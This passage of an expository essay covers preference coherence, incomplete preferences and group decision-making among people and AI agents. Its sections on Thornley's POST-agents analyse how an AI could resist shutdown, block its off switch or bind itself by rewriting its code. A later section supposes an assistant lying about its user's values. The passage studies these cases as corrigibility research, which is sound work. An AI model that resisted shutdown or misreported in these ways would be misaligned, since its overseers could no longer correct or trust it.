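The pizza contract assumes that David and John agree about how often each offer will come. Suppose David expects 80% of evenings to start with anchovy, when he has to give way, and John expects only 50% to. David will then sign only if John waives his veto more than twice as often as David does, and John will sign only if he waives it less than twice as often as David does, so no terms suit both. Wentworth and Lorell concede the problem and suggest that bets or insurance might solve it. If each man instead expects the other to give way more often, both will be too keen to sign, and their agreement may be another case of spurious unanimity.

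Private information is a further obstacle. John may not know how much David likes anchovy, and David can get better terms by exaggerating. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite analyzed bargaining between a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an object and can't be sure that a sale would benefit both. They proved that if nobody subsidizes the two and either can walk away, no procedure guarantees a sale every time one would be worthwhile. One commenter on the pizza argument cited this theorem and added that contracts may be expensive to make even without private information. Another pointed out that the members may dislike the bargaining itself, or the use of chance to decide whose veto counts.

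Some conflicts leave little to trade. A third commenter imagined the two men dying on a desert island, where a rescue boat might come with room for one. The commenter doubted that either would sign a contract that let the other be rescued, and thought it more likely that one would kill the other. Wentworth accepted a related limit on his argument, which is that if the trades that would close a gap can never occur, the group is indifferent between completing its preferences and leaving them as they are.

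Another commenter tested the contract on offers that arrive at random. Suppose offers to swap anchovy for pepperoni are three times as common as offers to swap mushroom for anchovy, and the contract therefore has John always waive his veto and David waive his with a probability of one third. If they start with mushroom and are offered anchovy and then pepperoni, they could end up with pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom, but two times out of three David will stop them at anchovy. Wentworth replied that the contract doesn't have to be the best one. He claims only that a group with such a gap can always find some improvement, so a plan that nobody can improve has no such gap.

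This reply is sound if the members can write any contract they like, enforce it and agree on how to share the gains. Soares himself accepted that many existing systems are even worse at taking guaranteed gains than at avoiding money pumps. The argument therefore predicts what very capable members would do when contracts are easy to make and enforce, but it applies much less to an ordinary market.

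### A single agent with preference gaps

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, objects that gaps don't have to lead to losses. His *There are no coherence theorems*, posted in 2023, argues that no theorem shows that agents are liable to follow dominated strategies unless they can be represented as maximizing expected utility. An agent with gaps can protect itself by never settling for an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. The traveller who gave up Boston plus a dollar for Austin would then refuse to swap Austin for plain Boston, so the dealer could not take her dollar.

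The pizza example needs a rule that looks ahead, and Thornley proposed one in reply to Wentworth and Lorell. Under this rule, an agent should not settle for an option if it can reach a better one through a series of trades. Suppose a single diner has the group's preferences, holds a mushroom pizza and knows that she can swap it for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. She can't stay with mushroom, because pepperoni is better. She takes the anchovy and then either keeps it or swaps it for pepperoni. Neither result is worse than any other pizza she could have had, and she still has no preference between the two.

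Thornley's rule is harder for two people to follow than for one agent. John won't accept anchovy unless he can rely on David to accept pepperoni afterwards, but once they have anchovy, David would rather keep it. David would need to promise to accept pepperoni, and that promise is a contract. The rule is therefore a better defence of a single agent with gaps in its preferences than of a committee.

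Wentworth objected that agents usually don't know which offers will come. Thornley answered that they can plan with probabilities. Suppose the diner thinks that if she takes the anchovy, there is a one in four chance she will then be offered pepperoni, which she would accept. By John's utilities, taking the anchovy is worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5, which is less than the 2 he gets from mushroom. By David's, it is worth 2.75, which is more than the 1 he gets from mushroom. Because the two disagree, she has no preference between taking the anchovy and keeping the mushroom, so she can keep the mushroom without following a dominated strategy. If she doesn't foresee the second offer, she won't know that she has missed anything, so the loss gives her no reason to change her preferences.

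Thornley allows for one other source of pressure. A designer or training process that looks ahead might give a short-sighted agent complete preferences because they lead to better results. But human designers can also choose to leave the preferences incomplete.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Sami Petersen, 2023) proves that an agent with incomplete preferences never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain if it follows a certain rule. The agent compares whole plans, rules out any that is worse than another available plan, and may choose any of the rest. If it reconsiders later, it can't switch to a plan it has already ruled out. The proof covers decisions of any finite size, including ones that depend on chance. It holds for agents that work backwards from the end and for agents that fix a plan and keep to it. It also holds for agents that plan afresh at every step, assuming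 that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent intends to do after it.

Petersen then considers whether such an agent would end up acting as if its preferences were complete, which he calls trammelling. The pizza contract shows why this is a concern. Of the four agreements in the table, only "keep both vetoes" is dominated. Under the other three, the group's choices match David's ranking if only John waives his veto, John's ranking if only David waives his, and the ranking with pepperoni first if both do. An agent that avoids the dominated plan will therefore act on those evenings as though it had a complete ranking.

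Petersen replies that we should look at what the agent was free to choose at the start. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay. He also considers agents that discover new options along the way. If the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two in the same class but none from different classes, its choice between the best options of different classes always remains open.

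Wentworth was not convinced. He thought the agent's preferences become complete when it picks its plan, so Petersen had only moved trammelling to the start. This matters if the agent is an AI with an off switch, because it might choose arbitrarily between a plan in which its operators press the switch and one in which they don't, and then stop anyone from interfering with the plan it chose. Petersen answered that his results gave some reason for optimism, but that he had not yet worked out how his rule would combine with the other conditions Thornley wants such an AI to satisfy. The exchange did not settle the question, and commenters were still linking to *Why Not Subagents?* in February 2026.

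### Preference gaps as a safety measure

An AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. Thornley wants to remove this reason by giving the AI preference gaps. His first version, a 2023 contest entry, prompted Wentworth and Lorell to write up their argument. The current version appears in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025). POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens up to the moment the AI shuts down. A POST-agent that makes paperclips prefers a one-day run with five paperclips to a one-day run with four, but it has no preference between any one-day run and any two-day run.

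In practice an AI can't choose exactly how long it will run, but it can make a long run more or less likely. Thornley argues that a competent POST-agent would never give anything up to do this. He compares it to someone at an ice cream shop who likes all the flavours on a prize wheel, has no preference among them, and so wouldn't bribe the seller to make the wheel favour one.

In his main example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow its shutdown or resist it.

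| | If it stops after the first step | If it stops after the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 90%) | 3 paperclips (probability 10%) |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 10%) | 2 paperclips (probability 90%) |

Resisting shutdown loses the agent one paperclip but makes a second step much more likely. An agent that maximizes the expected number of paperclips resists, since it expects 1.8 from resisting and 1.2 from allowing shutdown. A POST-agent compares the two options separately for each length. Allowing shutdown yields more paperclips whether the agent stops after the first step (1 against 0) or the second (3 against 2), so the POST-agent allows it.

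This reasoning requires that resisting leaves the agent worse off for at least one length and better off for none. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because resistance uses time and energy. He discusses two exceptions, but expects neither to cause much trouble in practice. An agent might block its off switch by accident, for example by building a factory on top of it. It might also take the fact that it resisted and survived as evidence that it is powerful, and so expect to achieve more in that case.

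A useful agent also needs a way to choose between an option that is better for short runs and one that is better for long runs. Suppose it can earn its user either $1 in the first step, or nothing in the first step and $3 in the second. Thornley proposes that the agent add up each option's value over the possible run lengths, ignoring how probable each length is. Over runs of one and two steps, the first option totals $1 + $1 = $2 and the second totals $0 + $3 = $3, so the agent chooses the second.

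According to Thornley, a competent agent never considers any length impossible, so every option it faces gives some probability to the same lengths. His adding rule then ranks all of these options, so in practice a POST-agent has no preference gaps for a contract to close. It still lacks an expected utility because it ignores the probabilities of the lengths, and this can make it violate the independence axiom.

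But the agent can still gain from a commitment like David and John's. Suppose an AI makes paperclips for one or two days, and its operators decide when to stop it. Half the time it starts slowly and would make 1 paperclip on the first day and 2 on the second, and its operators intend to stop it after one day. The other half of the time it starts fast and would make 2 on the first day and 1 on the second, and they intend to let it run for both days. The AI could interfere by blocking the off switch after a slow start and by shutting itself down early after a fast one.

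| | Slow start | Fast start |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | one day, 1 paperclip | two days, 3 paperclips |
| Interfere | two days, 3 paperclips | one day, 2 paperclips |

Half of the AI's runs last one day and half last two, whether it always interferes with the switch or leaves it alone. But if it always interferes, its one-day runs produce 2 paperclips instead of 1. Thornley's rule gives a total of 2 + 3 = 5 for interfering and 1 + 3 = 4 for leaving the switch alone. If the AI can bind itself before it knows which start it will have, it will commit to interfering unless the drawbacks outweigh the gain. A one-day run with 1 paperclip corresponds to the mushroom pizza, a two-day run to anchovy, and a one-day run with 2 paperclips to pepperoni.

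If the AI waits to see which start it has, it leaves the switch alone. Suppose it has had a slow start. There is a small chance that the operators will let it continue if it does nothing, and a small chance that an attempt to block the switch will fail. The run could then last one day or two whatever the AI does. A one-day run produces 1 paperclip and a two-day run produces 3, minus whatever the AI uses up by interfering. Interfering therefore reduces the output for each length, so the AI allows the shutdown.

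The contract argument shows that an agent able to bind itself could have a reason to override its off switch on particular occasions, and operators need the switch to work on every occasion. It doesn't show that a POST-agent would come to want a longer life, since the commitment leaves the proportions of short and long runs unchanged. An agent that follows earlier plans only to break ties would abandon the commitment after a slow start, because interfering would then be worse by its own preferences. The danger comes from agents that can bind themselves, for instance by rewriting their own code.

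Thornley recognized a version of this problem in 2023. An agent usually has a reason to protect its preferences from change, because a changed agent would make choices that look bad by its present preferences. This reason doesn't apply when an agent has no preference between two options and later comes to prefer one, because its new choices won't look bad by its earlier preferences. He called this a serious limitation and suggested training agents to value keeping their current pattern of preferences, though he didn't want to rely on that.

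Researchers have begun to train agents of this kind. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, use a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing trajectories of the same length, so the agent earns more by varying the length at random. They apply it to language models and to agents that learn by trial and error. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes their tests in gridworlds, which are simple maps on which an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. One score measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths, and the other compares the coins it collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. These scores can show whether training produces the choices that Thornley wants, but not whether an agent would keep making them once it could commit itself in advance, because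 the agents in these games can't do that.

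## Experiments on language models and simulated groups

The theorems about groups mostly assume that each member is coherent. Researchers can test whether a language model is coherent by asking it to compare the same options repeatedly. If it usually picks A over B, B over C and C over A, this single model's choices form the same cycle as the majority votes of Ruth, Sam and Tom.

### One noisy ranking or several

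Researchers have mostly treated such cycles as noise. They assume that each option has a fixed score, that chance shifts the scores of the two options slightly in every comparison, and that the model picks the option with the higher shifted score. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues fitted a version of this account to language models' pairwise choices. If this account is right, a model has a single ranking and sometimes departs from it by chance.

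Noise of this kind cannot produce every pattern of choices. Suppose a model with this kind of noise picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. A then scores higher than B, and B higher than C, so the gap between A and C is wider than either of the other two, and the model must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven models against this requirement, called strong stochastic transitivity. They were small open-weight models released between September 2024 and the spring of 2026, so the results may not apply to the largest current systems.

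Each model compared 50 items in each of four tasks. From each pair, it had to pick the American city with more people, the isotope with the longer half-life, the funnier joke, or the person a runaway car should sacrifice. The last task came from the Moral Machine experiment, which collected human judgments about self-driving cars. The researchers presented each task's 1,225 pairs in both orders and with four wordings, and they labelled the items with random letters, because models often favour a particular position or label.

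For each set of three items, the researchers measured how far a choice rate fell short of the required minimum. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from a single noisy ranking to see how large a shortfall chance alone would produce. The real shortfalls were significantly larger in nearly all cases, and remained so when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

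Some of these departures are tiny. With wording and order fixed, Qwen 3.6 35B's average shortfall on city populations was only 0.02 percentage points more than chance would produce, compared with 9.2 points more for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine task. For most purposes, Qwen is therefore a coherent judge of city sizes. The test is also approximate, because it infers the gap between two items' scores from the gap between their average win rates, which works best when the scores are close together.

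Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several transitive rankings and that chance determines which one it uses for each answer. A model that used Ruth's, Sam's and Tom's rankings a third of the time each would pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability two thirds. To test the idea, they fitted a mixture of up to five noisy rankings to each model's answers and estimated how often the model used each one. From these frequencies they calculated an effective number of rankings, which is 2 for two equally common rankings and about 1.4 for a split of 90% to 10%.

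| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

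(An asterisk marks a fit that did not settle reliably.)

One ranking was enough in eight of the 28 cases. The highest figures are the least certain, because in tests on artificial data the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

The researchers also tested how well the mixture predicted choices between pairs they had held back. It did at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine task. Chawla and colleagues attribute the small gains on jokes and city populations to the models having close to one ranking there. Their figures don't fit this explanation, since five of the seven models had several rankings for jokes and OLMo 3 had almost five for cities.

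### What the mixture leaves open

A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings, with weights of 29% and 12%, and 41st in its main one. Denver is the country's 19th largest city. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion" and speak of plural values only for the moral and aesthetic tasks.

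They also fitted the mixture to human answers from the Moral Machine experiment and found about 2.6 effective rankings. The most common, with a weight of 59%, places children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. The next, with 26%, places doctors and executives above children and pregnant women. Gemma 4's single ranking resembles the first. Similar statistical patterns in people and models can have different causes, because the human rankings may belong to different people, whereas all of a model's answers come from the same network.

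The researchers say they are only describing how models behave, not claiming to explain the mechanism. They cannot distinguish a mixture of rankings from noise that affects related comparisons in similar ways. A model might also weigh different considerations in different comparisons, as the candidate did with rank and salary. Since the mixture does not account for wording or order, some of its rankings may only reflect how the researchers asked the question.

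The sizes of the violations are another reason for caution about attributing most of them to a mixture of rankings. On half-lives, OLMo 3, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 each needed only one ranking, but their shortfalls exceeded chance by 7.7, 4.1 and 3.1 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 needed about four rankings and exceeded chance by 2.1 points, and GPT-OSS needed two and exceeded it by 1.9. If a mixture of rankings caused most of the violations, we would expect larger violations in the models with several rankings. Something else must be contributing, at least in the models with one ranking.

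Some patterns would rule out a mixture of rankings. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the claims "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in a mixture the three choice rates can add up to at most 200%. No mixture could describe a model that made all three choices nearly every time.

A model with several rankings is easier to exploit if it switches between them during a conversation. Suppose the broker offers his three swaps to a model that uses the partners' rankings equally often, and that his fees are too small to affect its choices. If it draws a new ranking for each answer, it accepts each swap with a probability of two thirds and completes the circle about 30% of the time (8 in 27). If it keeps one ranking for the whole conversation, it never completes the circle. We can't tell from the experiment which case is closer to the truth, because each comparison came in a separate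 prompt.

### A network as a pool of subagents

Chawla and colleagues describe a model that uses one ranking at a time. In Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, by contrast, all the subagents contribute to every output. Each subagent i is a probability distribution Pᵢ over the possible outcomes, such as the next word a language model might produce. The network combines them by multiplying their probabilities:

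P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ ÷ Z,

where the weights β add up to one and Z rescales the results so that the probabilities do too. This is the same geometric average that identified the winning horse from Ruth's and Sam's partial information.

Lee and colleagues define a subagent's utility for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, ln Pᵢ(o). The logarithm of the pooled probability is then, apart from a constant, a weighted sum of the subagents' utilities, as in Harsanyi's formula. A subagent benefits from the pool if its average utility is higher when outcomes occur with the pool's probabilities than when they occur with its own.

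With only two outcomes, two members who differ can never both benefit. Suppose member i gives the first outcome a probability of xᵢ and the pool gives it x. The member's average utility under the pool is

x·ln xᵢ + (1 − x)·ln(1 − xᵢ).

To find the gain, we subtract the same expression with xᵢ in place of x, which leaves

gain = (x − xᵢ) · ln(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)).

The logarithm is positive if the member thinks the first outcome more likely than not, and negative if it thinks the opposite. So the member gains only when the pool leans further than it does towards the outcome it already considers likelier. But the pool always lies between the two members. If they give the first outcome 60% and 90%, an equally weighted pool gives it about 79%. The first member gains 0.08, but the second loses 0.25. If they give it 20% and 90%, the pool gives it 60% and both lose. Changing the weights moves the pool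 back and forth between the members but never beyond them. (A member at exactly 50% neither gains nor loses, and the other still loses.)

With a third outcome, both members can gain, because they can share a favourite and differ about the other two. The following numbers come from the general construction in Lee and colleagues' proof.

| | Outcome 0 | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% |
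| Member 2 | 89.9% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Pool, by multiplying | 97.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Pool, by averaging | 89.9% | 5.05% | 5.05% |

Multiplying the probabilities nearly eliminates outcomes 1 and 2, because each is very unlikely according to one of the members. The shared favourite becomes more probable, and each member's average utility rises from −0.33 to −0.20. If the network averages the probabilities instead, each member's utility falls to −0.56. The paper proves that averaging can never make one member better off without making another worse off. Averaging is equivalent to letting a randomly chosen member decide, and that member may favour an outcome that the others consider almost impossible.

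Even with multiplication, some groups have no positive weights that benefit every member. If a member that benefits is itself a pool of smaller subagents, some of those subagents can still lose.

The step from probability to utility is the weakest part of the theory. Lee and colleagues defend it by pointing out that developers train language models to give high log-probability to the training text. But training averages the log-probability over text that other people wrote, while the theory averages it over outcomes that the pool itself produces. Similarly, a forecaster who earns points for accuracy wants to give rain the right probability, but that doesn't make the forecaster want it to rain.

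The premise is easier to defend when a system's predictions are also its actions, as when a language model writes the word it has predicted. Even then, it oddly implies that member 1 should not act on its own distribution, because its utility would be highest if outcome 0 happened every time. Under this definition of utility, a member can gain only if the pool is more predictable than the member. The result about three outcomes may therefore be more about certainty than about subagents getting what they want. Developers also train models with rewards for good answers, and in that training the log-probability of existing text is no longer the main objective.

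We also cannot infer from the mathematics that a network contains subagents. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some chance can be split into any number of different members greater than one. They accept that the members need not match any identifiable part of the network, and describe the theory as a baseline for reasoning about such parts if they exist.

They apply it to the "Waluigi effect", the observation that training a model to be helpful can make it easier to prompt into the opposite character. If training gives more weight to a friendly component while keeping the model's output close to what it was, another change has to offset this. By the theorem, an opposed component must gain weight, but only if no friendly component loses any.

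### A shared word that nobody preferred

A group of language models can develop a bias that its members lack. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found this using the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and try to pick the same word (*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, 2025). Flint, Aiello and colleagues extended the work to many group sizes (*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, 2025).

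In their version, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both get 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent has a record of its last five meetings but no information about the rest of the group. The game ends when at least 98% of recent meetings have produced a match, or after 1,000 rounds. A match on either word earns the same points, so an agent whose only goal is points has no reason to prefer one match over the other.

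Flint and colleagues used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, which date from 2024 and early 2025. All the agents in a group used the same model. With two words and five remembered meetings, an agent can be in only 1,365 memory states. For each state, the researchers recorded the probability that the model would pick each word, and the simulated agents drew their choices from these probabilities. They report that the results closely match those of games in which the models answer directly.

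They ran the game 1,000 times with 24 agents for each of the four models and eleven pairs of words, chosen because they touch on social biases. Three kinds of change appeared:

- *Amplification.* The agents slightly favoured "Mexican" over "American" at the start, and the groups settled on it more often than that initial lean would suggest.
- *Creation.* The agents started out neutral between "White" and "African", but the groups settled on "African" more often.
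- *Reversal.* The agents initially favoured "straight" over "gay", but the groups tended to settle on "gay".

Flint and colleagues give examples of all three with both Llama and GPT-4o. The direction can also depend on the model. Agents based on all four models started with almost the same tendencies towards "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

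Agents that look neutral in the initial test can still produce a biased result, because the test covers only the empty memory state, one of 1,365. Suppose an agent with no memories picks each word half the time, but after a failed match it picks "African" 60% of the time, whichever word it used before. Asking the agent once, before it has any memories, would not reveal this tendency. But early mismatches are common in a group, and each one gives "African" a small advantage that later agents copy.

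Whether the group has overruled its members depends on what we count as their preferences. If an agent prefers whatever earns it more points, it is indifferent between agreeing on "gay" and agreeing on "straight", so either convention respects the Pareto condition, and the group has only broken a tie in a predictable direction. If we treat the agents' first choices as their preferences, every member prefers "straight" and the group still settles on "gay". That reading is harder to defend, because the researchers asked each model to predict what a "Player 1" would pick, partly to avoid setting off its safety training. On either reading, a test of one agent would miss the group's bias.

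As the number of agents grew, one word won a larger share of the games, until it won every game in which the group reached agreement. In GPT-4o groups of increasing size, "African" won 62.6%, 72.0%, 98.1% and finally 100% of the games. Chance stopped affecting the result with only two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", but Qwen with "Black" and "White" needed about 10,000. Group size could also reverse the bias. Llama agents favoured "straight" in groups of up to five and "gay" in groups of six or more.

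A few chance matches at the start can fill most agents' memories with the same word in a small group, but in a large group chance averages out, and any systematic tendency in how agents respond to their memories decides the result. Flint and colleagues calculated what happens in an infinitely large group, where the share of agents in each memory state follows a fixed path. Agreement on either word may be stable once the group reaches it, but all the agents start with empty memories, so the path always leads to the same word. In a few cases it leads to neither word, and large groups of Llama agents failed to settle between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

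### Failing to agree about nothing

Groups can fail to reach a decision even when their members have nothing to disagree about. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) describes a game in which each agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50. In each round, every agent proposes a number, explains its choice and reads the others' proposals. The agents succeed if, within 50 rounds, they all settle on the same starting number and at least two thirds vote to stop. No agent benefits from one number over another.

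The researchers ran 600 simulations without any malicious agents, using two small models from 2025, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Only 41.6% ended in a valid agreement. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded more often than groups of 16 (46.6% versus 33.3%). Groups that failed usually ran out of time.

Suspicion caused some of the failures. Qwen3-14B groups succeeded 75.4% of the time when their instructions didn't mention malicious agents, but 59.1% of the time when they were told that some agents might be malicious, although every agent was honest in both cases.

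The members had no conflicting values, so Arrow's theorem and Condorcet cycles don't explain these failures. The groups lacked an aggregation rule. If every agent had followed the instruction "take the lowest starting number", they would have agreed after one exchange of messages. The agents had to invent such a rule during the discussion, and often they didn't. Berdoz and colleagues tested only two small models from one family, so we can infer little from the success rates about what stronger models could do. But the results do show that a group can share aims and still fail to reach a decision.

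### When a group counts as one agent

If members with the same aims can fail to act together, we need a way to tell when a group does act as one. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) call a group a collective agent if we can predict its joint behaviour by treating it as a single rational agent with a goal. If we change something about the members or their surroundings, and make the corresponding change in the single-agent description, that description must still predict how the group responds.

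Anything maximizes a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, so even a stone would count as an agent if having a goal were enough. Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes in some circumstances. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a group whose members never adapt cannot be a non-trivial agent.

Their main example is a common type of learning system with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and it does well if its predictions are accurate. The actor picks an action, and it does well if the critic gives that action a high score. Neither part has the reward itself as its objective. Suppose the first of two actions brings a reward 30% of the time and the second 70%. An accurate critic scores them 0.3 and 0.7, so the actor picks the second. If the two chances are swapped,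 the critic's scores change and the actor switches to the first.

The pair therefore behaves like one agent that maximizes reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this description remains correct however we change the rewards or the effects of the actions. The description explains why the system has a reason to influence its surroundings to get more reward, which is hard to see from the goals of either part. The proof covers a single decision with a critic that already predicts perfectly, so a real system may fit the description less well during training.

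Two agents with the same utility function don't necessarily act as one agent. Suppose each chooses 0 or 1. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they both choose 0, a payoff of 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If both are at 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would choose 1 for both. The two agents would too if each assumed that the other would match its choice. Whether they form a collective agent depends on how they reason about each other as well as on what they want.

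Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how well the single-agent description fits groups that vote. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. If a country's pollution is q and the world's total is Q, a citizen's utility is

a·q − b·q² − d·Q²,

where a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. The researchers changed the citizens' values of a, as a tax or a campaign might, and worked out what each country would then do. They compared this with a simpler model in which each country is one agent with a utility function of the same form. A neural network learned to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries'.

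They tried three voting rules. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, the country picks the pollution level with the highest total utility, and each citizen pays for any loss their report causes the others, so citizens do best by reporting honestly. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle proposal. Under a random dictator, a randomly chosen citizen decides. The errors below are sums over the five countries. The constant guess is the pollution each country would choose, on average, if nobody's preferences had changed.

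| Voting rule | Change in error | Error, constant guess | Error, each country as one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | −95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | −88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | +9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

The first result follows almost directly from the set-up. Adding up the citizens' utilities gives a formula of the same form, with the totals of a, b and d in place of one citizen's values. A country that maximizes this sum therefore fits the simpler model exactly, so the small remaining error must come from estimating the model.

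Under median voting, the country acts like the citizen in the middle. When preferences change, the citizen in the middle can be a different person, who cares more or less about the world's pollution. The simpler model lets only the country's own benefit from pollution vary, which probably explains the slightly worse fit.

With a random dictator, a citizen drawn at random decides, so the same preferences can lead to different decisions. Whoever decides is coherent, but no single utility function for the country can predict who will be drawn. This resembles the mixture that Chawla and colleagues fitted to language models, in which each answer may come from a consistent ranking even though no single ranking fits all the answers.

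The percentages measure how well we can predict a country by treating it as a single agent, compared with guessing that it never changes. This is a fairly lenient test. We can find utility functions that exactly reproduce any one set of pollution levels, so the real test is whether one method of translating the citizens' preferences works across many changes. The percentages also don't measure whether the pollution level is good or the vote is fair. In principle, the single-agent model could perfectly predict a country with a permanent dictator, even though nobody else's preferences would count.

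## From aligned agents to an aligned system

Two formal results show that AI agents found to be aligned when tested individually may not form an aligned team. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) considers a forbidden capability that requires two others. If one agent has the first and another has the second, neither is dangerous alone, but the pair is. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe on every input when they run alone and still be unsafe as a pair.

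We can't tell from these theorems how often the inference fails. That depends largely on whether the agents have the same goal and the same information.

### One goal and two plans

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes identical goals from symmetric ones. Teammates who win a prize together or not at all have identical goals, while rivals who each want to win it for themselves have symmetric goals.

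Suppose two agents work for one company, and each must choose procedure X or Y without hearing from the other. An agent that chooses X earns 10 for the company if the other also chooses X, and nothing otherwise. An agent that chooses Y earns 5 whatever the other does. Both agents know this and care only about the company's total.

| | Second agent chooses X | Second agent chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
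| First agent chooses X | 20 | 5 |
| First agent chooses Y | 5 | 10 |

The agents' preferences don't conflict, and every aggregation rule that meets the Pareto condition ranks the four results the same way. But the agents can still get stuck on the worse plan, like the two agents that chose between 0 and 1. If both choose Y, the company gets 10, half of what it could have had, but an agent that switched alone would cut the total to 5.

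The shared goal does make the better plan easier to reach. If p is the probability that the other agent chooses X, then choosing X yields 20p + 5(1 − p) on average and choosing Y yields 5p + 10(1 − p). X is better when p is above 1/4. An agent that cared only about its own earnings would compare 10p with 5 and choose X only when p is above 1/2.

One agent can solve the problem by announcing that it will choose X, and the other will follow because neither has any reason to lie. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect such failures to become rarer as AI agents get better at communicating, except when there is no time to communicate.

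A driving experiment illustrates the exception. One GPT-3.5 model was trained to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but a more capable driver would still need to know which convention the other car follows.

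### Three faithful assistants

Now suppose the agents serve different people. Nora, Omar and Pia need a weekly meeting, and each has an AI assistant that faithfully represents them. The table shows how much each person values each day, relative to their worst day.

| | Nora | Omar | Pia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $100 | $0 | $30 | $130 |
| Wednesday | $90 | $100 | $0 | $190 |
| Friday | $0 | $40 | $100 | $140 |

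If the assistants vote on two days at a time, Monday beats Wednesday, Wednesday beats Friday and Friday beats Monday. The majority's preferences are not transitive, so the order of the votes will determine which day is chosen.

If every assistant has a veto and the meeting is currently set for Friday, it stays there, because Pia's assistant blocks both alternatives. If it had originally been set for Monday, Nora's assistant would have kept it there. The vetoes prevent the group from cycling between options, but they leave its preferences incomplete.

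Adding up the values with equal weights gives a complete and transitive ranking with Wednesday at the top. But someone has to decide that a dollar counts the same whoever would pay it. If Pia's dollars counted double, Friday would win by $240 to $190.

The sum also depends on honest reports. If Pia's assistant claims that Monday is worth $100 to her, Monday's total rises to $200 and beats Wednesday. Pia gains $30, so an assistant that cares only about her interests has a reason to lie.

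Each assistant can do exactly what its user intends under all three rules, yet the chosen day can depend on the rule. Nobody can judge whether the whole system is aligned without deciding how to weigh the three users' intentions.

More capable assistants may make such conflicts worse. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. They also describe a 2024 benchmark, GovSim, in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Even with the most advanced of the 15 models tested, the shared resource survived in only 54% of runs. Newer models may do better, but each agent can still gain by taking more than its share.

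### Copies that have read different files

Copies of one model may share a goal and initial beliefs, but they will disagree or make mistakes if they see different evidence. Suppose three copies inspect a batch of medicine, and each reads a different laboratory report. One batch in ten is contaminated. Each report contains a warning sign that is three times as common in contaminated batches as in clean ones, and the signs are independent.

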